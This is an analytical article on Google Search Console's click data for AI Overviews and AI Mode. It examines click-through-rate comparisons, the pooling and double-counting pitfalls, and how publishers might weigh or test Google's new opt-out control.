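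So the 0.15% figure mostly reflects one very large site and is a poor guide for other sites. It is probably also too low for the whole web. Google repeated on 1 December that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. At a CTR of 0.15%, even 2 billion clicks would require 1.3 trillion impressions a week, or more than 500 for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews each month. If a typical answer showed links to five sites, each person would have to see over 100 AI answers a week. That is hard to believe, so either Google's "billions" is wrong or the average CTR is well above 0.15%.

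Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable, had a CTR of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% in the main Performance report over the same period. He saw the same pattern on many similar sites and the opposite on others. He also polled his followers on X and LinkedIn, and somewhat more respondents reported a higher CTR in the main report than in the AI report. The result is close to Google's 50%, though the respondents are not a random sample of site owners.

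Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, also described a ten-site check on 1 December, the day before Schwartz published his figures. The sites may be Schwartz's, but other people were posting comparisons at the time, including Nati Elimelech, whose LinkedIn chart Schwartz mentions. The two results should count as one sample unless someone confirms that the sites are different. Southern's "combined" CTR is also ambiguous. It may pool the ten sites, in which case one large site could again determine the result, or it may only combine AI Overviews and AI Mode.

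### How both results can be true

A pooled AI CTR of less than half the web CTR doesn't contradict Google's claim about half of sites. This invented example has two small businesses and two large publishers:

| Site | Search overall: impressions | Search overall: clicks | Search overall: CTR | AI features: impressions | AI features: clicks | AI features: CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
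| Dentist | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% |
| Encyclopedia | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2.0% | 400,000 | 800 | 0.2% |
| Newspaper | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 3.0% | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| All four, pooled | 2,020,000 | 50,300 | 2.5% | 604,000 | 1,900 | 0.3% |

Half of these sites, including the plumber's and the dentist's, have a higher CTR in AI features, as Google says. But the pooled CTR for AI features is about one-eighth of the overall rate, because almost all the impressions come from the encyclopedia and the newspaper.

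The pooled rate shows how many visits the web gets for each AI link that people see, if the sample represents the web. A site owner who wants to know whether a CTR of 0.5% is normal needs the spread of rates among similar sites instead.

### Five small businesses

Sanchez compared the AI and overall rates of five client sites from 5 September to 4 December 2026. All five had a higher CTR in AI features:

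| Client | AI features | Search overall | AI rate divided by overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% | 1.9 |
| Trash can cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% | 1.6 |
| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% | 1.7 |
| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% | 3.9 |
| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% | 4.8 |

If each site had an even chance of doing better in AI features, all five would do so only about 3% of the time, so the pattern probably reflects something about these businesses or how Sanchez chose them. He included only clients with enough AI traffic to compare, and his agency sells search marketing, so it benefits if business owners think AI answers are worth pursuing. He also writes in the article's summary that AI did better on "most sites", which may mean he left out some where it didn't.

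Small service companies might do well because an AI answer can't perform the service. It can explain what a bail bond is, but a reader who needs one posted still has to contact a company. A reader who only wanted a definition doesn't have that reason to click.

Google's stricter counting of AI impressions probably also contributes to the gap. The commercial cleaning and portable storage companies have the largest advantage in AI features and by far the lowest overall rates. A site with an overall CTR of 0.25% probably often appears far down the results page, where ordinary links count as impressions even if nobody sees them. Some of the difference between 0.25% and 1.2% may therefore come from those links rather than from people preferring the AI links.

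### News publishers

Wilson-Beales got a less favourable result, though he doesn't give the rates. Most of the sites he checked had a lower CTR in AI features than overall, so Google's claim wasn't true of them. He adds that his sites are not a fair sample of the web and that he isn't saying Google is wrong. Publishers could easily be in the half of sites that does worse, because readers can often learn who won a match or when a strike begins from the AI answer itself.

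In Search, AI features brought a noticeable minority of the typical site's web clicks. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site and the click-through rate fell on most.

Wilson-Beales correctly concludes that appearing more often doesn't necessarily bring more readers, but a falling CTR doesn't mean that a site is losing AI clicks. If a site goes from 10,000 AI impressions with a CTR of 2% to 20,000 with a CTR of 1.5%, its clicks rise from 200 to 300. The CTR falls because the added impressions lead to clicks less often than the earlier ones. A publisher needs the number of clicks to tell whether a drop in CTR comes with a loss of clicks.

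The gap was much wider in Discover. On most of the publisher sites, AI features accounted for a large share of Discover impressions but a much smaller share of clicks, and one site got almost no AI traffic from Discover. This result holds whether or not the main Discover totals include the AI figures. For example, if AI impressions equal 40% of the main total and AI clicks equal 10%, the AI CTR is a quarter of the main CTR either way.

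Wilson-Beales offers two explanations. The AI features in Discover may give people enough information that they don't visit the site, or Google may use them for stories that would have earned few clicks anyway. He recommends starting with the stories that have the most AI impressions and comparing each one's AI CTR with its overall Discover CTR for the same dates. The stories with the widest gaps might share a topic or format, or have headlines that reveal too much.

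For two sites, Wilson-Beales split the pages with the most AI clicks by publication date. Recent articles had a higher AI CTR than older ones on both sites. They also had a higher CTR in the sites' overall Search figures, so the result may reflect how people respond to news in general. He also looked only at pages that had already done well, so the result may not apply to everything a newspaper publishes. Older articles still supplied a meaningful share of the AI clicks to these pages, so an archive may be more useful in AI answers than its age suggests.

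### Comparing pages of the same kind

A site's overall click-through rate (CTR) combines very different pages. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reported on 7 December that AI features had a lower CTR than regular results across whole sites, but a higher CTR on the same pages for every page type except homepages.

This sounds contradictory, but it can happen when AI features and ordinary results lead to a different mix of pages. Suppose a software company has a homepage and a set of how-to articles:

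| | Search overall: impressions | Search overall: clicks | Search overall: CTR | AI features: impressions | AI features: clicks | AI features: CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Articles | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Added up | 10,000 | 390 | 3.9% | 4,100 | 70 | 1.7% |

The company's articles have a higher click-through rate in AI features, but the site's total rate there is less than half its overall rate. Most of its ordinary clicks come from people who search for the company by name and go to the homepage. Very few of its AI impressions come from such searches, so the AI total looks low by comparison. An owner who saw only the bottom row might conclude that AI links don't work for the site, though they work rather well for nearly all of its pages.

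If the pattern holds up, it explains much of the disagreement among site owners. A company that many people search for by name will tend to see AI features do worse, while a little-known company whose visitors mostly arrive through general questions will tend to see the opposite. The pattern also supports Wilson-Beales's advice to judge news, explainers, reviews and lists each against its own overall rate.

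*Google AI CTR Benchmarks* (Mankle, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Siege Media, has the largest sample so far, with 143 sites broken down by industry and type of page. Southern's result about page types may rest on this study, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. With ten randomly chosen sites, an estimate of the share that do better in AI features could easily be off by 30 percentage points. With 143, the margin of error is about 8 points. The margin is larger for any single industry, and an agency's sample is unlikely to be random.

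Individual consultants have also studied their own figures, as Haynes (2026) did in *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC*. Such accounts can show site owners how to use the reports, but one person's data can't establish what is normal.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Nearly all of these comparisons, including Google's, measure the AI features against a total that already includes them. According to Google's help page, the AI data belongs to the "Web" search type. An owner should choose that type in the Performance report before comparing the two, to keep image and video searches out of the total.

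If a site never appeared in both an AI feature and the ordinary results for the same search, including the AI data in the total would do little harm. The overall CTR would be an average of the AI and ordinary rates, weighted by impressions. AI features would have a higher CTR than Search overall exactly when they had a higher CTR than ordinary links, but the gap would look smaller than it is. For example, with 4,000 AI impressions at a 1% CTR and 6,000 ordinary ones at 3%, the overall CTR is 2.2%, so AI features appear to trail by 1.2 percentage points when they trail ordinary links by 2.

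Sites often do appear in both places, and this is where the comparison can go wrong. The Performance report then counts only one impression for the page, as Mueller confirmed in January, but it still counts the clicks on both links. In both rows of this example, the site gets 20 clicks on its AI links and 15 on its ordinary links:

| | AI impressions | AI CTR | Ordinary impressions | Ordinary CTR | Impressions in the total | Overall CTR |
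|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in both places | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1,000 | 1.5% | 2,000 | 1.75% |
| Always in both places | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1,000 | 1.5% | 1,000 | 3.5% |

People click the AI link more often than the ordinary one in both cases. But in the second case, the AI rate of 2.0% is well below the overall rate of 3.5%, so the site would count against AI features in Google's claim. If a site always appears in both places, its AI rate cannot be higher than its overall rate.

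The share of sites whose AI links do better than their ordinary links could therefore be higher than 50%. But Google's stricter rule for counting AI impressions makes AI features look better than they are. Without more data from Google, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Because of this overlap, subtracting the AI figures from the total doesn't give the ordinary CTR either. In the second row, it would leave 15 clicks and no impressions. Subtraction should be fairly accurate only for clicks, because each click belongs to a particular link.

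An owner can still work out a range for the CTR of ordinary links. These links had at most as many impressions as the total, and at least the total minus the AI impressions. Dividing the remaining clicks by these two numbers gives the lowest and highest possible CTR.

Sanchez gives enough detail to compare AI links with ordinary links for the vehicle title company. It had 1,710 clicks from 60,500 AI impressions, and these were about half of all its clicks from Google. That puts its total at roughly 3,420 clicks and, at its overall CTR of 1.45%, about 236,000 impressions. The other 1,710 clicks came from between 175,500 and 236,000 ordinary impressions, a CTR of 0.7% to 1.0%. The CTR of the company's AI links was thus about three to four times that of its ordinary links, but only about twice its overall CTR. Some of the difference between AI and ordinary links must still come from ordinary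 links that Google counted but nobody scrolled down to see.

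## What the click data can say about lost traffic and opting out

Search Console now counts the visits a site gets from AI features, but it cannot count displaced clicks, the visits the site loses to those features. Counting them would require knowing what the same searchers would have done without the AI answer.

Suppose 100 people ask how to get rid of moss in a lawn, and an AI Overview links to a gardening site. Three people click that link and five click the site's ordinary link further down, so the site gets eight visits. If 20 people would have visited without the overview, the site lost 12 visits. If only six would have, because other sites ranked higher, it gained two. The owner sees three AI clicks in both cases.

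A fall in a site's total traffic doesn't measure displaced clicks either. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* mentions a Berlin guide for expatriates whose founder reported losing 70% of its traffic to AI Overviews. AI Overviews may have caused a loss that large, but traffic also changes with a site's rankings and with public interest in its subject, and the founder has no similar site unaffected by AI answers to compare it with.

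Experiments can estimate the loss for sites in general. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews cut clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, and that citations supplied about 8% of all clicks. If the 8% is a share of clicks on results pages with an overview, people made roughly nine fewer clicks on ordinary links for each click on a citation. If it is a share of clicks across all searches, the ratio is closer to three. PPC Land adds that clicks on ads stayed flat. Site owners can't simply multiply their AI clicks by either ratio to estimate their own loss, because each ratio is an average over all the sites that participants might have visited.

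The distinction has already mattered in court. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the US judge who had found that Google illegally monopolized search, declined to require Google to let publishers opt out of its AI products. No publisher had testified about the existing opt-outs, and he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied the evidence, too late for that case but in time for regulators in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India. She works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but she is right that a claim about lost traffic needs this kind of evidence, which a publisher's count of its AI clicks would not have provided.

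Two respondents to the CMA's consultation, the European Publishers Council and Guardian Media Group, asked for figures on how AI features affect traffic compared with traditional search. The CMA did not add these figures to what it expects from Google.

### What the opt-out control does

Site owners can now weigh the clicks they get from Google's AI features against opting out of those features. The opt-out control is in Search Console's settings and covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, every site is included by default. If the owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in these features and stops using its pages to write the answers. Google expects to extend the control to more features.

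The setting applies to a property and everything below it. A folder registered as its own property follows the parent's setting unless the owner changes it. Under Google's rules, an owner could exclude example.com/business/cats and leave the rest of example.com in, although PPC Land calls this a domain-level control. *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that since October, Google has notified the owner of the whole domain when a property below it overrides the parent setting. The notice should help publishers whose departments manage their own sections.

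The address has to be exact. In Search Console, https://www.example.com/ is not the parent of https://example.com/, so excluding the first does not exclude pages at the second.

Google has promised not to use a site's choice about opting out as a ranking signal. This promise covers where the site's ordinary links appear, not how many people click them. Some publishers might still fear that Google would punish them in other countries for opting out in the UK, and the CMA added a provision against such retaliation to its rule.

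Opting out doesn't keep a site's content out of AI training. For that, the owner needs Google-Extended, a separate instruction in the site's robots.txt file. Opting out also doesn't change a shop's choices about Google's product listings and ads. Before the control existed, an owner could use the "nosnippet" instruction to keep a page's text out of AI Overviews, but that also removed the text under the page's ordinary link, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*.

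### The risk to Top Stories

News publishers shut out of an AI Overview may lose a place in Top Stories as well as source links. NewzDash looked at results for trending news that had a Top Stories box, and found the box inside the AI Overview in 15.5% of cases in the United States and 17.46% in the UK. The embedded and standalone boxes did not appear together, so a publisher shut out of the overview might have no other Top Stories box to appear in.

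John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, expects that opting out "will likely remove publishers from Top Stories inside AI Overviews". Google had not confirmed this when Wilson-Beales wrote about the new data on 1 December. Search Engine Journal reported in August that NewzDash planned to test the effect of opting out directly. NewzDash's percentages cover trending news, not everything a newspaper publishes, and it gave no sample sizes or dates with them.

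If Google counts those headlines in the generative AI report, a publisher's total AI clicks already include the clicks at risk. Otherwise, the publisher could lose those clicks in addition to that total.

### The decision as a sum

For an owner who cares only about visits, the decision is a subtraction:

Net change = clicks regained through ordinary results − AI clicks given up

Search Console has reported clicks from AI features since December. Wilson-Beales advises publishers to add up their AI clicks from Search and Discover, section by section, and to treat the total as the traffic they would put at risk by opting out. He warns that the actual loss would be smaller, because some of those readers would arrive through ordinary results instead.

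The first number is harder to find, and publishers can easily overestimate it. When a site opts out, Google still shows the AI answer and cites other sites. Google warns owners that other sites' content "may appear similar to yours". Opting out therefore doesn't restore the old results page. These invented figures show a gardening site's clicks in one month under three conditions:

| Condition | AI clicks | Ordinary clicks | Total |
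|---|---|---|---|
| The site stays in AI answers | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| The site opts out | 0 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| Google shows no AI answers to anyone | 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 |

This site loses 3,000 visits a month because of AI answers. If it opts out, it regains 400 ordinary clicks but gives up 1,500 AI clicks, a further net loss of 1,100. The owner is right to be angry about AI answers, but opting out would be a mistake, at least in terms of visits. Search Console shows the owner the first row, and the second only after opting out, but the third remains unknown.

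To break even, the site would have to regain all 1,500 clicks. That could happen if the AI answer were much worse without the site's content, for example if the site had test results that nobody else has published. It is unlikely for advice on moss, which many other sites can supply. Sections with many AI impressions and almost no AI clicks are the safest to withdraw, because the site would lose few clicks even if it regained none.

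The subtraction treats all clicks as equally valuable, which may be wrong for a particular site. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that the updated version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment still found no difference in click quality with and without overviews. But that comparison covers all clicks, so it doesn't show whether clicks on AI links are as valuable as clicks on ordinary links. A publisher that can measure this on its own site should weight the two kinds of clicks by their value.

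Publishers might get a different result if they opted out together. Google's answer about moss hardly changes if one gardening site leaves, but if most of them left, Google would have fewer pages to draw on and might write a worse answer or none at all. Each site could therefore lose by leaving alone even if all of them would gain by leaving together. The CMA's rule allows a publisher's rivals to opt out too, but doesn't require them to.

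Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London argue that an opt-out is an ineffective remedy because it neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. Davies worked at Google until 2022, according to Search Engine Journal. Counting only visits, the calculation tends to support their argument. But the stronger bargaining position that the CMA expects publishers to gain wouldn't appear in click data.

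### One site that opted out

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of opting out came before Google released click data. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) describes excluding his own site from the AI features for 28 days, probably in September or October, and then letting it back in. Southern reported on the same site in November, estimating that AI clicks made up 21% of its total.

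The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day. These fell to zero within an hour after Shepard opted out, although Google tells site owners to expect a day or two. They returned almost as quickly when he reversed the setting. In the search he used as an example, the site's ordinary link stayed in first place throughout. Search Console showed only total clicks, so he estimated the AI clicks from the difference between the two periods.

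| Measure | Shepard's figure |
|---|---|
| AI impressions as a share of all search impressions | About 10% |
| CTR in AI features | About 0.9%, with a range of 0.7% to 1.1% |
| CTR in Search overall | About 0.4% |
| AI clicks as a share of all search clicks | About 21% |
| Rise in the CTR of ordinary links while the site was in AI answers | About 2.3% |
| Share of clicks that depended on AI features, including that rise | About 23% |

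The figures are reasonably consistent. With a tenth of the impressions and a click-through rate of 0.9%, AI features would get about 22% of the clicks on a site that averages 0.4%. But Shepard's range for the AI click-through rate implies a share of about 18% to 28%.

The click counts are also small. At the middle of his range for impressions, the site had about 7,500 search impressions and 30 clicks a day, or 840 clicks in 28 days. The estimated effect of opting out is a loss of about 190 clicks. If he compared two 28-day periods, chance alone could easily move the difference by 75 clicks either way. The loss was therefore probably real, but it could have been anywhere from about 14% to 32% of the site's clicks.

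Shepard calls the rise in ordinary clicks a "halo effect" and suggests that people trust a site more when they see it twice on a page. If he is right, a site that opts out would lose ordinary clicks as well as AI clicks. The evidence is thin. The 2.3% rise is about 15 clicks over the whole test, and chance alone could produce a much larger change. Search Console also combined AI and ordinary clicks on the same page, so any AI clicks that his analysis failed to separate would look like extra ordinary clicks. These would be most common on the pages with the most AI impressions, where he found the strongest effect.

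Comparing total clicks shows only the net loss. A 23% loss could consist of 21% from AI clicks and 2% from ordinary clicks, which is Shepard's breakdown, or of 30% from AI clicks with 7% regained through ordinary links. The 23% figure is more useful than the 21% for someone deciding whether to opt out, and it depends on fewer assumptions.

Other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the site's rankings or public interest in its subject. In October, Google began moving inline links higher in AI answers more often, which could have raised AI clicks after the site came back. Reversing the setting does make the test better than a simple before-and-after comparison, since a steady decline in traffic would not have turned around on the same day. Shepard publishes advice on getting cited in AI answers and had worked on this for his own site, so he may have had more to lose than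 most site owners. He cautions other owners against assuming that his numbers apply to them.

Shepard does not appear to have published a comparison of his estimate with Google's own count since 1 December. The check should be easy, because the release included clicks going back to at least early September. If he was right, his report will show an AI CTR of about 0.9% on the days when the site was included. Search Engine Roundtable covers the same subject and has similar rates, which makes his estimate plausible but doesn't test it.

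Google's count of AI clicks and an opt-out test could together also settle whether there is a halo effect, which neither can show alone. Suppose a site lost 190 clicks in the 28 days after opting out. If Google had counted 250 AI clicks in a comparable period before, ordinary links gained 60 clicks after the opt-out. If it had counted 170, ordinary links lost 20, consistent with Shepard's belief that they lose clicks too.

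### A better test

A publisher with many similar sections could avoid most of the problems of comparing one period with another. It could pair sections that have similar subjects and traffic, then toss a coin to decide which one in each pair opts out of the AI features. A change in season or in Google's layout would affect both groups about equally. Google's current rules seem to allow this test on folders that the owner registers as separate properties.

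Suppose each half had 10,000 clicks in the month before the test, 1,500 of them from AI features, and these clicks during it:

| Sections | AI clicks | Ordinary clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in | 1,575 | 8,925 | 10,500 |
| Opted out | 0 | 9,450 | 9,450 |

The sections that stayed in grew by 5%, and the others would presumably have grown as much. Opting out therefore removed 1,575 AI clicks and restored 525 ordinary ones, a net loss of 1,050 clicks, or 10%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a loss of 5.5%.

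The publisher should compare clicks and ignore average position. A page that leaves an overview also loses the overview's position in Search Console. This can look like a penalty from Google even though the page's ordinary ranking hasn't changed. The publisher would have to track the ordinary links separately to check Google's promise about ranking.

The two halves can also interfere with each other. If Google can no longer cite the publisher's lawn section, it may cite the garden tools section instead. The tools section then gains clicks because of the test, so the comparison exaggerates the loss. Choosing sections on unrelated subjects reduces this problem. The publisher should leave out the homepage, which gets most of its search visits from people searching for the publisher's name, and discard data from the first few days, while Google processes the change.

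Few publishers have enough similar folders for a precise result. The page-level controls that Google must offer in the UK by March 2027 would let them randomize hundreds of pages. Google told the CMA that making these controls automatable or fast-acting would be disproportionate, so setting up such a test may take a lot of manual work. Pages on the same subject are more likely to replace one another in AI answers, so randomizing whole topics would work better than randomizing single pages.

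Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only what one publisher gains from having its links in AI answers. It could not measure how much traffic the web loses to AI answers, because Google would show them to searchers in both halves of the test. Adding up the results from many publishers would not give that total either. If the publisher in the example loses 1,050 clicks, some of those readers probably visit the sites that Google cites in its place, so the web as a whole probably loses fewer than 1,050 visits, perhaps none. To measure the total loss, researchers have to hide the answers themselves from randomly chosen searchers, as Agarwal and Sen did with a browser extension and Google can do on its own pages.
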